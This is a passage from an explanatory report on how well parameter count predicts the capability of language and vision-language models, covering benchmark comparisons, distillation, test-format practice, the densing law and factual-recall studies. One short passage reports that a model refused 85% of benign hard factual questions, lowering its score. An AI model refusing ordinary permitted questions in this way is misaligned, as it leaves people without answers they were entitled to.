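| 10 or more | 93 | 88 (95%) |

When two models differed less than twofold in parameter count, size predicted which would score higher no better than chance. The larger model nearly always scored higher when the difference was tenfold, though by a modest margin. The best model under 7 billion parameters scored 41.5%, and the best open model of any size scored 51.9%.

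Size predicts scores much less well on the film-clip benchmark. Its 4B models form 30 pairs with models from other families that are about seven to ten times as large, again going by the names. The larger model scored higher in only 17 pairs (57%), and two pairs tied. LLaVA-Video-32B and Gemma 3 27B account for most of the larger models' losses, as both scored below nearly every 4B model from another family.

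Even a tenfold difference in parameter count is a safe guide to capability only if the models are otherwise similar, and a difference of less than twofold is not a useful guide even then. Between twofold and tenfold, size is reasonable evidence when nothing better is available, but the two models' scores on a relevant test are better evidence.

### Abilities for which size is a poor guide

In the colour study, the correlation with whole-model size was strongest for counting objects of a given colour (0.76) and recognising objects by their colour (0.71). It was much weaker for reading numbers hidden in patterns of coloured dots, as in colour-blindness tests (0.25, not statistically significant). It was negative for colour illusions (−0.35), though this could also be chance.

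The older studies also found that performance improved with size on some tasks but not others. Accuracy in mechanical reasoning rose with size overall, but R² was practically zero for problems about gears and for those about liquids. Larger models were better at understanding people's intentions, but not at describing a scene from another person's viewpoint.

None of the 37 models scored above chance on the viewpoint test, so a correlation with size would have been hard to find even if size does help. The result therefore applies to the models of that period, and a later model might do well. In the more recent *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which gives models tasks designed for children, larger models were generally more accurate, with scores following roughly an S-shaped curve. However, every model stayed near chance on mental rotation, which requires imagining how an object would look when turned.

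The effect of model size can vary widely between questions in the same exam. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 41 points higher than the 2-billion-parameter version on Kim and colleagues' Taiwanese civil-service questions, but only 12 points higher on the Japanese questions, where the 7-billion-parameter version did worse than the 2-billion one.

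## Smaller models that beat larger ones, and why

Developers often introduce a small model by comparing it with a much larger one that it beats. Here are five pairs from 2026 in which the smaller model scored higher on at least one benchmark:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Benchmark | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (April 2026) | Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 8B, 27B | about 4B effective, 27B | MMMU-Pro | 52.6, 49.7 |
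| Qwen3.5-9B (March 2026) | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (2025) | 9B, 30B | 9B, 3B | MMMU-Pro | 70.1, 63.0 |
| STEP3-VL-10B (January 2026) | GLM-4.6V (2025) | 10B, 106B | 10B, 12B | MMMU | 78.1, 75.2 |
| Penguin-VL-2B (March 2026) | InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 2B, 8B | 2B, 8B | V* | 83.8, 70.7 |
| ArgusVLM-256M (March 2026) | SmolVLM-2B (2025) | 0.26B, 2B | 0.26B, 2B | GQA | 55.3, 49.2 |

In every pair, the smaller model is also newer, and its developer reported both scores. The Penguin-VL pair combines scores from two separate tables because Penguin-VL's developers didn't compare the two models directly. Two of the larger models are much larger only in total parameters. GLM-4.6V has 20% more active parameters than STEP3-VL-10B, and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has a third as many as Qwen3.5-9B.

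### Where the larger models still won

Google DeepMind reports in its model card that Gemma 4 E4B beat Gemma 3 27B on MMMU-Pro, MATH-Vision (59.5% to 46.0%) and OmniDocBench, which tests turning documents into text. The smaller E2B also won on MATH-Vision and OmniDocBench but lost on MMMU-Pro (44.2% to 49.7%). E4B also won easily on Faure and colleagues' film clips, so its lead doesn't depend on Google's choice of tests.

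The Qwen3.5 figures are Alibaba's own, as reported by VentureBeat. The largest Qwen3-VL may still beat the 9B model on MMMU-Pro. It scored 72.4% in tests by StepFun, another Chinese developer, though scores from two developers aren't strictly comparable.

The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes StepFun's STEP3-VL-10B as matching or beating models 10 to 20 times its size, and compares it with two larger open models on 40 multimodal tests. With a single chain of reasoning per question, it beat GLM-4.6V on 20 tests, lost on 19 and tied on one. It beat the largest Qwen3-VL on only two. Many of its 38 losses to Qwen3-VL were by less than 2 points, but it lost by 9 points on PixMo-Count, a counting test.

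*Penguin-VL* (Zhang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) compares two sizes of its model with other models of similar size. Its results can also be used to compare Penguin-VL-2B with the larger InternVL3.5-8B, which does better on 17 of 22 image and video benchmarks. The smaller model leads by 13 points on V*, a test of small details in photographs, and by 23 on Charades-STA, which asks when something happens in a video. It trails by 20 points on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams.

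The V* result may have little to do with either model's parameters. In the visual-token experiment described earlier, InternVL3.5-8B did about as well as Penguin-VL-2B once it had a high enough token limit.

*Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 256-million-parameter version of Sony AI's ArgusVLM beat SmolVLM-2B on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, the larger model scored slightly higher, 87.7% to 87.3%.

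Scores also depend on who runs the test. InternVL3.5-8B got 39.7% on MMMU-Pro in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 59.1% in StepFun's. The teams may have used different prompts or different versions of the benchmark. The 19-point gap is larger than any lead in the table above, so comparing scores from different reports means little.

### More computation per answer

A model can raise its score without adding parameters by using more computation on each question, either writing out its reasoning at length or trying several times.

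STEP3-VL-10B has a mode that does both. The model answers the question 16 times independently, then reads all 16 attempts and writes a final answer. Here is how often it beat the two larger models in each mode:

| STEP3-VL-10B's mode | Wins against GLM-4.6V | Wins against Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| One line of reasoning | 20 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Sixteen attempts, then a final answer | 30 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

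The parameters are the same in both rows, so the extra wins come from the extra computation, although StepFun trained the model specifically to combine its attempts. The larger models had no such mode in these tests.

If all the answers are about the same length, generating 17 with a model that has 10 billion active parameters takes nearly eight times as much arithmetic as generating one with a model that has 22 billion. The smaller model may still be the better choice for someone who is short of memory, since it needs far less.

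Gemma 4 E4B had a similar advantage over Gemma 3 27B, because it reasoned in writing before it answered and the older model did not. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, labels E4B's results "Thinking" for this reason. Written reasoning can make a very large difference, as it did for the smaller E2B in the relational puzzles described earlier, so we can't tell from Google's comparison how much of E4B's lead comes from better parameters.

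Qwen3.5-9B also generates long outputs. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), an outside evaluation, ranked it first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but it generated more than 200 million tokens during the tests. The 4-billion-parameter version ranked first among models under 5 billion and also generated more than 200 million tokens.

### Learning from a larger model

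Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. StepFun used it for STEP3-VL-10B, fine-tuning it on answers from an unreleased in-house model. Later in training, a reward model compared STEP3-VL-10B's answers with those of a more capable teacher model.

A distilled model's score partly reflects its teacher's abilities. If the teacher is much larger, a large model was still necessary, but only during training. StepFun's published experiments vary the encoder, the optimizer and one feature of the architecture, but not the teacher, so they don't show how well STEP3-VL-10B would do without its teacher.

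Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of distillation, though only for a vision encoder. They trained Penguin-VL's encoder partly to reproduce the output of an existing one. In a small-scale version of the experiment, leaving out this step lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 34.6 to 32.6.

The paper also presents its method as a way to avoid contrastive (CLIP-style) training on tens of billions of images. This is only partly true, because although the new encoder needed far fewer images, it learned from an existing encoder that had started as a contrastively trained model and had needed a great many.

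### Better parts of the same size

In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) replaced one part of a model at a time and kept the rest the same. They trained each version for 6,000 steps and averaged its scores on four tests of captioning and answering questions about images. They then built Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter model that matched models four times its size on some benchmarks.

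The table combines their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and averaged five benchmarks:

| Change | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language backbone: LLaMA-1-7B to Mistral-7B | 62.5 | 67.6 | 5.1 |
| Vision encoder: CLIP-ViT-H to SigLIP-SO400M | 57.4 | 60.7 | 3.3 |
| Further training of the SigLIP2 encoder: none to 240 million images | 32.4 | 39.2 | 6.8 |
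| SigLIP2's image size: fixed to flexible | 39.2 | 45.9 | 6.7 |
| Encoder's starting point: SigLIP2 to a small language model | 45.9 | 49.3 | 3.4 |

The gains in the first two rows aren't comparable with those in the last three, because the benchmarks are different. But every change in the table improved the model without making the language backbone larger.

LLaMA-1-7B and Mistral-7B are about the same size, but Mistral was much better at text, scoring 60.1% on the MMLU exam compared with LLaMA's 35.1%. The vision-language model with Mistral as its backbone was also better than the one with LLaMA, a difference that parameter count would not have predicted.

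The encoder swap also changed the image resolution. CLIP-ViT-H received images 224 pixels wide and SigLIP-SO400M received images 384 pixels wide, so sharper images may account for some of the 3.3 points. A third encoder, EVA-CLIP-5B, also used the smaller images. It has about ten times as many parameters as SigLIP-SO400M but scored slightly lower, at 60.2. Laurençon and colleagues suspect that its developers hadn't trained it enough.

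"What matters when building vision-language models?" concludes that the quality of the language backbone matters more than that of the vision encoder. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since it rests mainly on one swap of language models and one swap of encoders. The two language models were also 25 points apart on MMLU, while the two encoders were only 5 points apart on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification. A bigger improvement in the encoder might have produced a bigger gain.

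The last three rows help to explain Penguin-VL's performance. Most developers start with an encoder such as SigLIP2, which has already learned to match images with captions. Zhang and colleagues instead started with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and adapted it to process image patches. They argue that it performs well mainly because of better visual representation, more than because of scale.

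Penguin-VL's experiments partly support starting an image encoder from a language model's parameters. With the same training images, the same backbone and flexible image sizes, Penguin-VL's encoder beat SigLIP2 by 3.4 points. More training and flexible image sizes, which any developer can use, each made about twice as much difference to SigLIP2. The encoders also differ in their internal design, so the 3.4 points don't come only from the starting parameters. A cleaner test used Penguin-VL's design throughout and a tenth of the images. Starting from the language model's parameters gave an average score of 34.6, compared with 31.3 for random parameters.

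The ranking of the encoders may also depend on how much data they get. With a tenth of the images, SigLIP2 scored 36.7 even with a fixed image size, while the new encoder scored 34.6, so a team that tested only at that scale would probably have kept SigLIP2.

Better data can also improve a model without changing its size. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti et al., 2024) reports that Idefics3-8B clearly outperformed Idefics2-8B. Idefics3's training included a new document dataset 240 times larger than earlier open ones. But Idefics3 also has a newer language backbone, so data isn't the only possible cause.

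### Practising for the test

A newer model may also score higher because it was trained on more questions of the kind the benchmark uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from cheating, which is training on the actual test questions. For instance, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data because most benchmarks use that format.

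They studied 56 text-only models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

Here r is the score expected from guessing, C is the training compute, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark.

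The team then trained every model on the same data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant.

Training on 600,000 maths problems may teach maths as well as the format of the test, so equal practice might hide a real difference in ability. Another experiment avoided this problem because it needed no extra training. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead when the test compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. A large lead appeared when the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the team removed the list of options. For these benchmarks at least, the newer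 models seem to have been better mainly at answering multiple-choice questions.

Practice also changed the rankings. The average model moved 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K, and one moved 21 places.

Differences in training compute still mattered after the models had equal practice. Among the older models, compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after it. For a given amount of compute, the newer models' best scores were still modestly higher, though the gap was about a sixth of what it had been. Llama 3 8B still closely matched Llama 2 70B, because its developer had trained it for much longer and the two had used similar compute. So practice doesn't explain every case of a small model matching a large one.

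Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found something similar for models that developers had fine-tuned to reason about maths. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with such training scored 27 points higher on average than the original model. Wang and Heckel gave all of them the same short preparation:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, mainly to learn the format.
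2. It then answers the benchmark's questions many times, without seeing the correct answers.
3. Training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer to each question.

After this preparation, the gap almost vanished. Because the preparation uses the test questions themselves, the team also prepared models on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

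The preparation is itself a kind of reinforcement learning, which several of the fine-tuned versions had already undergone. Their gains may therefore have been real but quick for other models to acquire. One model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, was an exception and kept its lead, which suggests that distillation can teach more than the format of a test.

These studies used text-only models, but something similar may explain ArgusVLM's results. GQA gives credit only if the answer matches the expected wording exactly, so a model can lose points by giving a correct answer in a full sentence. Among 500-million-parameter models, ArgusVLM beat SmolVLM by 12.9 points on GQA but by only 0.4 on POPE's yes/no questions. The 256-million-parameter ArgusVLM also scored ten times as high as the SmolVLM of the same size on a measure that compares a caption's wording with short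 human captions. A difference that large probably reflects the style of the captions as well as their accuracy. Huang and colleagues didn't give both models the same training, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Practice may have helped STEP3-VL-10B too. Its pre-training data contained about 15 million samples of educational material, including exam questions from school to university level, and MMMU consists of university-level questions. StepFun removed copies of benchmark questions from the fine-tuning data, which guards against memorized answers but not against practice on similar questions.

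Penguin-VL's strengths also match its training data. Documents, charts, tables and text reading made up 37.5% of its image fine-tuning samples, and maths made up 8.9%. The 2B model beat InternVL3.5-8B at reading documents but lost badly at maths. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a shortage of maths data held their model back.

### Whether architecture was the cause

In none of the five cases does the evidence establish that architecture caused the smaller model's win:

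| Smaller model | How its design differs | What else could explain the win | Evidence for architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Per-layer embeddings | Newer training, written reasoning | None that isolates it |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Mostly recurrent layers, no experts | Newer training, long answers, three times as many active parameters | Indirect |
| STEP3-VL-10B | Large vision encoder, no experts | Distillation, reinforcement learning, exam data | One feature tested, with no average effect |
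| Penguin-VL-2B | Encoder made from a language model | Image resolution, data, a teacher encoder | A small gain in a partly controlled test |
| ArgusVLM-256M | Same general design as SmolVLM | Data, answer format | None |

The evidence that Qwen3.5's design helps is indirect. Merrill and colleagues' hybrid language model, in which three quarters of the layers were recurrent, needed far less data than an ordinary Transformer to reach the same MMLU score. Qwen3.5-4B has the same proportion, with 24 of its 32 layers using a recurrent mechanism, according to its model card. The design could therefore have helped the 9B model as well, but nobody has published a version of that model with ordinary Transformer layers and the same training.

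StepFun tested DeepStack, a feature that Qwen3-VL uses to feed information from inside the encoder into several layers of the backbone. StepFun trained small-scale versions with and without it. The average over ten benchmarks was 42.8 both times, although individual scores moved by up to 5 points in either direction. StepFun left DeepStack out of the final model.

Laurençon and colleagues provide a better test of architecture, in which a smaller model did beat a larger one. They compared two ways of connecting the same encoder to the same backbone. In a fully autoregressive model, the visual tokens join the words in a single sequence, as in the models described at the start. In a cross-attention model, extra layers inside the backbone let the words draw on the image directly. These layers gave the cross-attention model 1.3 billion more parameters, and it used 10% more computation to answer.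 These were the average scores:

| | Fully autoregressive | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and backbone frozen | 60.3 | 66.7 |
| Encoder and backbone also trained | 69.5 | 67.3 |

The larger model was 6.4 points better when the team trained only the new parts, but the smaller one was 2.2 points better when the team also adjusted the encoder and backbone with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. The better architecture therefore depended on the training method. The models differed only modestly in size, so this isn't evidence that a different architecture can make up for several times fewer parameters.

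### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of architecture would train the competing designs itself, with these things the same for each:

- the training data, including any answers from a teacher model
- the amount of training compute
- the quality of any pre-trained parts, or else random starting parameters
- the resolution of the images
- fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
- the computation allowed for each answer, counting repeated attempts
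- the prompts, the scoring and the amount of practice with the test format

Some settings, such as the learning rate, shouldn't be identical across architectures, because the best value may differ. Laurençon and colleagues found that the autoregressive model's training became unstable when they updated all its parameters in the ordinary way. Training with LoRA instead solved the problem. A fair comparison tunes the settings for each architecture separately, with the same amount of tuning for each.

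The researchers would also have to decide whether to match total or active parameters, since they usually can't match both when the test includes an MoE model.

Finally, the test needs at least two sizes of each design. Suppose a small model with design A beats a large one with design B. If a small model with design B also beats the large one, something probably went wrong in training the large model, and the result isn't evidence for design A. If the small B model does worse than both, size helps within design B, and A's advantage was big enough to outweigh it. None of the five comparisons above included both sizes of both designs, trained the same way.

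## Which abilities depend on parameter count

In all five pairs in the last section, the smaller model was also the newer one. If newer models did more with each parameter on every task, parameter count would be a poor predictor of how models of different ages compare. Two findings about text-only language models suggest that the improvement varies by task. Newer models need far fewer parameters to reach a given score on reasoning, coding and exam questions, but they seem to need about as many as before to recall obscure facts.

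### Capability density

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 3 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 9 billion, its density is 3.

The team trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and used them to estimate how larger ones would do. It works out a model's effective size in four steps:

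1. Fit the reference models' loss to L = aN^−α + bD^−β. The loss here covers only the worked answers to benchmark questions.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the benchmark score for each loss. The small reference models mostly score no better than guessing, so this step uses stronger models from the MiniCPM-3 series.
3. Read that curve backwards to find the loss, L̂, that matches the tested model's score.
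4. Set D to a trillion tokens and solve the first formula for the effective size, N̂:

N̂ = ((L̂ − bD^−β)/a)^(−1/α)

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models, using five benchmarks of exam questions, logic, maths and code. Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the highest density achieved by each date and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they call the densing law. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

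### What a 3.5-month doubling time implies

If the size needed for a given score halved every 3.5 months, it would fall about 11-fold a year (2^(12/3.5) ≈ 10.8). A model with 70 billion parameters would be matched by one with 6.5 billion after one year, 600 million after two, and 56 million after three. The ordinary embedding table of Gemma 4 E2B alone has 400 million parameters, so the trend can't continue for long at any fixed level of ability.

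The required size hasn't fallen at a constant rate either. On MMLU alone, the 2024 paper's fitted slopes imply that it fell about 6-fold a year before ChatGPT's release and about 14-fold a year afterwards. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. Over three years, a doubling time of 3.3 months implies a reduction factor about 50% larger than one of 3.5 months.

### Weaknesses of the measure

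The effective sizes are extrapolated far beyond the reference models. A density of 3 gives Gemma-2-9B an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, about 33 times the size of the largest reference model. The formula in step 4 also becomes unstable for strong models. As L̂ approaches bD^−β, the loss that a reference model of unlimited size would still have, the effective size goes to infinity. With an α of 0.3, for example, halving the gap between the two multiplies the effective size by ten, so a modest gain in score can produce a very large gain in estimated density.

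Density also combines the effects of better training and more training. The reference models' size is calculated for a trillion training tokens, regardless of how many the tested model was trained on. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger and better datasets. Some of the trend therefore comes from developers using more compute to train small models, which the scaling laws already predict will improve performance.

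Training on material that resembles the test is another possible cause. Xiao and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models for this reason, but they warn that many developers now include material similar to instruction-tuning data in pre-training. Some of the apparent gain probably comes from familiarity with the test format, as with the newer models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested.

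Shrinking an existing model usually doesn't raise its density. Of five models made by pruning or distilling larger ones, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the others weren't trained enough after compression.

"Densing Law of LLMs" leaves multimodal models to future work, but Google's results allow a very rough check. Gemma 3 27B came out about a year before Gemma 4, so the law suggests that a Gemma 4 model with about 2.5 billion parameters should match it. Gemma 4 E2B, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, beat Gemma 3 27B on two of the three visual benchmarks mentioned earlier. That fits the law, but E2B also reasoned in writing before answering, which density doesn't take into account.

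### Efficiency measured in compute

Other researchers have asked how much less training compute a given ability requires each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model and fitted

score = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the training method. The team estimated k within each of three Llama families and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With each year of progress, a newer model could therefore reach the same score with about six times less compute (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9).

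The plausible reduction ranges from none to 50-fold, mainly because k is so uncertain. The estimate is 4-fold a year using only the Llama 2 family and 20-fold using only Llama 3.1. The method also assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the team didn't have enough data to test.

A 6-fold fall in compute is compatible with an 11-fold fall in parameter count. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so both falls would occur if developers trained the smaller model on about 1.8 times as many tokens. The two estimates use different models and benchmarks, so their compatibility doesn't confirm either one.

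Other estimates vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an AI risk research institute, estimates algorithmic progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models catching up with an ability that another model already has. The estimate includes gains from post-training and measures progress from the first model to reach each level of ability. If that model used compute wastefully, the next models to reach the same level look like a large advance.

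Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with a typical recipe and dataset from each of several years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better architectures and training settings together reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. The training runs were tiny, at most 10¹⁹ operations each, and the tests were fairly easy. But the experiment separates the effect of data from that of architecture and training settings, which comparisons of released models can't do.

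Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so these statements don't show whether its models have grown.

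Kaplan also points out that pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A model can therefore become much more capable in that stage without any change in its size or pre-training loss.

### Recall of obscure facts

Factual recall seems to follow a different pattern. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested recall with 1,400 questions, in seven tiers of difficulty, that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as when a little-known university was founded or what field a rarely cited computer scientist works in. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, released the paper in April 2026 and has since revised it. The figures here are from the latest version unless stated otherwise.

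Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of total size (R² = 0.91). Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points, so each doubling added about 5.

Among the 41 MoE models, total parameter count predicted recall better than active parameter count, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41. In the first version, the figures were 0.79 and 0.51. Total count is probably the better predictor because training stores facts in all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use. The gap in R² may exaggerate the difference, because active counts cover a narrower range than total counts, which lowers their R².

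Li then added release date to the fit, for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to facts, scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points, which isn't significantly different from zero. Li also made the same kind of fit for four established benchmarks, using scores that developers had published:

| Test | Content | Models | R² with log size | Change per year at the same size |
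|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.91 | +1.1 points |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 10 | 0.90 | +0.4 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 30 | 0.71 | +7.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.69 | +9.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 30 | 0.52 | +23.9 points |

Scores on the two tests of pure recall barely changed, while scores on the other tests rose quickly. The SimpleQA result comes from only ten models, but it is valuable because Li didn't write the questions.

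The 95% interval for the release-date effect runs from −0.04 to 0.33 points a month. Under the same fit, the top of that range is equivalent to making a model about 1.8 times larger each year, and the central estimate is equivalent to making it about 1.3 times larger. The data therefore rule out a yearly gain near 11-fold in factual recall but are consistent with slow progress.

Li's selection of questions builds in some dependence on size. Li assigned the questions to tiers using six "landmark" models. Tier 4, for example, consists of questions that Qwen3-235B answered correctly and Qwen3-32B didn't. Li also dropped questions that a weaker landmark got right and a stronger one got wrong. The R² of 0.91 is therefore probably higher than it would be for obscure facts chosen without looking at any model's answers.

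Refusals also distort the scores. On tier 5, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall score was 21.5 points lower. Li counts a refusal as not knowing the answer, so a model that refuses often may know more than its score suggests.

Written reasoning helped much less than on the visual puzzles described earlier. The average gain was 2.3 points across 30 pairs of results with and without reasoning, and there was no benefit in the hardest tier. Thinking for longer may help a model retrieve a fact, but it can't supply one that the model never stored.

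### What the reanalysis changed

Li used an AI coding agent for the experiments and the writing, and the first version contained serious errors. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran the code and published a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong.

The code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said that it didn't. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a small model that got 10 questions right and 190 wrong in a tier of 200 should have scored −0.9, but the code gave it 0. Removing this floor lowered the average score of models under a billion parameters from 0.05 to about −0.39, but that of models above 500 billion only from 0.57 to 0.51. The R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815.

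They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. Roughly a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by several well-cited people. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

These problems matter most when researchers use the fitted line in reverse, to estimate a closed model's size from its score. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. With both corrections, Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion, though they warn against trusting that number too. Li's latest version removes 89 of the questions and the penalty for wrong answers, and gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Because the estimate changes more than sixfold with the scoring rule, it can't be used to tell which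 of two closed models is larger.

The finding about release date held when Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the test with separate adjustments for each developer and each model family, without the open landmark models, and with and without the floor. At a given size, scores changed by at most 0.4 points a month, in a version of the test for which the densing law predicted 1.2. They disagree with Li's claim to have falsified the law, because Xiao and colleagues hadn't meant it to cover the recall of rare facts.

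### Why facts take up room and skills take less

Both findings can be true if training can compress skills much further than facts. A method for adding two numbers works for any pair, so a model that has learned it doesn't need to store each sum. A smaller model might learn the method from clearer examples. But a model can't infer from other facts that a particular university opened in 1940, so it has to store that date.

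Recording a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, because there are 526 possibilities. Li cites estimates that language models can store 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with a billion parameters that stored nothing else could hold at most about 220 million founding years.

That is far more than Li's questions require, so even a small model has room for any particular fact. But its parameters have to serve everything in the training text, and it mostly retains what appears often. A larger model can also retain rarer facts. If ten times the parameters hold ten times as many facts, and each tier of questions covers facts roughly ten times rarer than the tier before, then every tenfold increase in size will let the model answer about one more tier, which would produce the straight line that Li found.

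*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) gives some direct evidence that models can learn skills separately from facts. The study trained models on anonymised text so that they would learn language but few facts. One with 3 billion parameters answered 3.8% of questions correctly on LAMA, a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary version. Increasing the parameter count from 135 million to 1.7 billion raised the anonymised models' scores only from 0.7% to 3.9%, while the ordinary versions rose from 12.5% to 34.7%. When answering from a passage supplied with the question, the anonymised models estimated the reliability of their own answers more accurately than the ordinary ones did.

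*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against a simple link between parameter count and factual knowledge. It describes WikiExpert, a model trained on 8 trillion tokens, half of them study material derived from Wikipedia. The model's SimpleQA score rose from 7.2 to 23.5, higher than the scores of two much larger models, DeepSeek-V2 (236 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (405 billion).

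A developer can fit many more chosen facts into a model of a given size than ordinary training does. Li's flat trend describes how developers have trained models so far, and most of those models were probably well short of their storage limit. Total parameter count is still a reasonable guide to how many obscure facts a model knows if its developer didn't specifically teach them.

### Does this hold for visual knowledge?

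A vision-language model gets most of its textual facts from its language backbone, so Li's results should largely apply to questions that need such facts. Those results support comparing models by total rather than active parameters. On Li's fitted line, a model the size of Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B would score about 14 points higher on obscure facts than one the size of Qwen3-VL-32B, although the larger model has fewer active parameters.

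To name a rare bird or a landmark in a photograph, a model needs a vision encoder that preserves the details distinguishing it from similar ones, and must have learned which name goes with those details. The backbone can supply facts stored under that name only after the model has identified the subject. Many developers use the same encoder throughout a model family, so a larger model may store more facts about a bird without being any better at recognising it.

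There is little direct evidence. *WikiVQABench* (2026) tested 15 models on 344 questions that combine pictures with knowledge from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Accuracy ranged from 24.7% for SmolVLM-256M to 75.6% for InternVL3-78B, or about 20 points for each tenfold increase in size, slightly more than Li found for text. But this estimate uses only the two models at the extremes, which differ in much more than size, and a model could answer wrongly because it failed to recognise the picture or because it didn't know the fact.

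Two other benchmarks are meant to separate these causes, and the results of both suggest that size helps less with the visual part. *See the World, Discover Knowledge* (2025) tested, in Chinese, whether models could recognise an object and answer a factual question about it. Scores generally rose with size, but the link was weaker among mid-sized models, especially for recognition, where some larger models did worse than smaller ones. The paper attributes good recognition more to the quality of the training that links images with text than to size.

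*Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) plotted the scores of Qwen models against their size. Larger models scored higher overall, but they gained much less on questions that need visual knowledge from outside the picture. The paper concludes that extra capacity mainly helps models memorise textual knowledge. The evidence comes from one developer's models, and the smaller gains on these questions could also mean that the training images contained few examples of what the questions covered.

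A better test would show a model a picture of Stonehenge in one question, give it the name in another, and ask for the same fact both times. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) does this for landmarks, foods and everyday objects, and excludes questions that a model can guess without the picture. No published version seems to both cover rare species and compare many model sizes with the same encoder. Such a test could show whether a larger backbone recognises more species or only recalls more facts about those it can already name.

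## What predicts capability better than size

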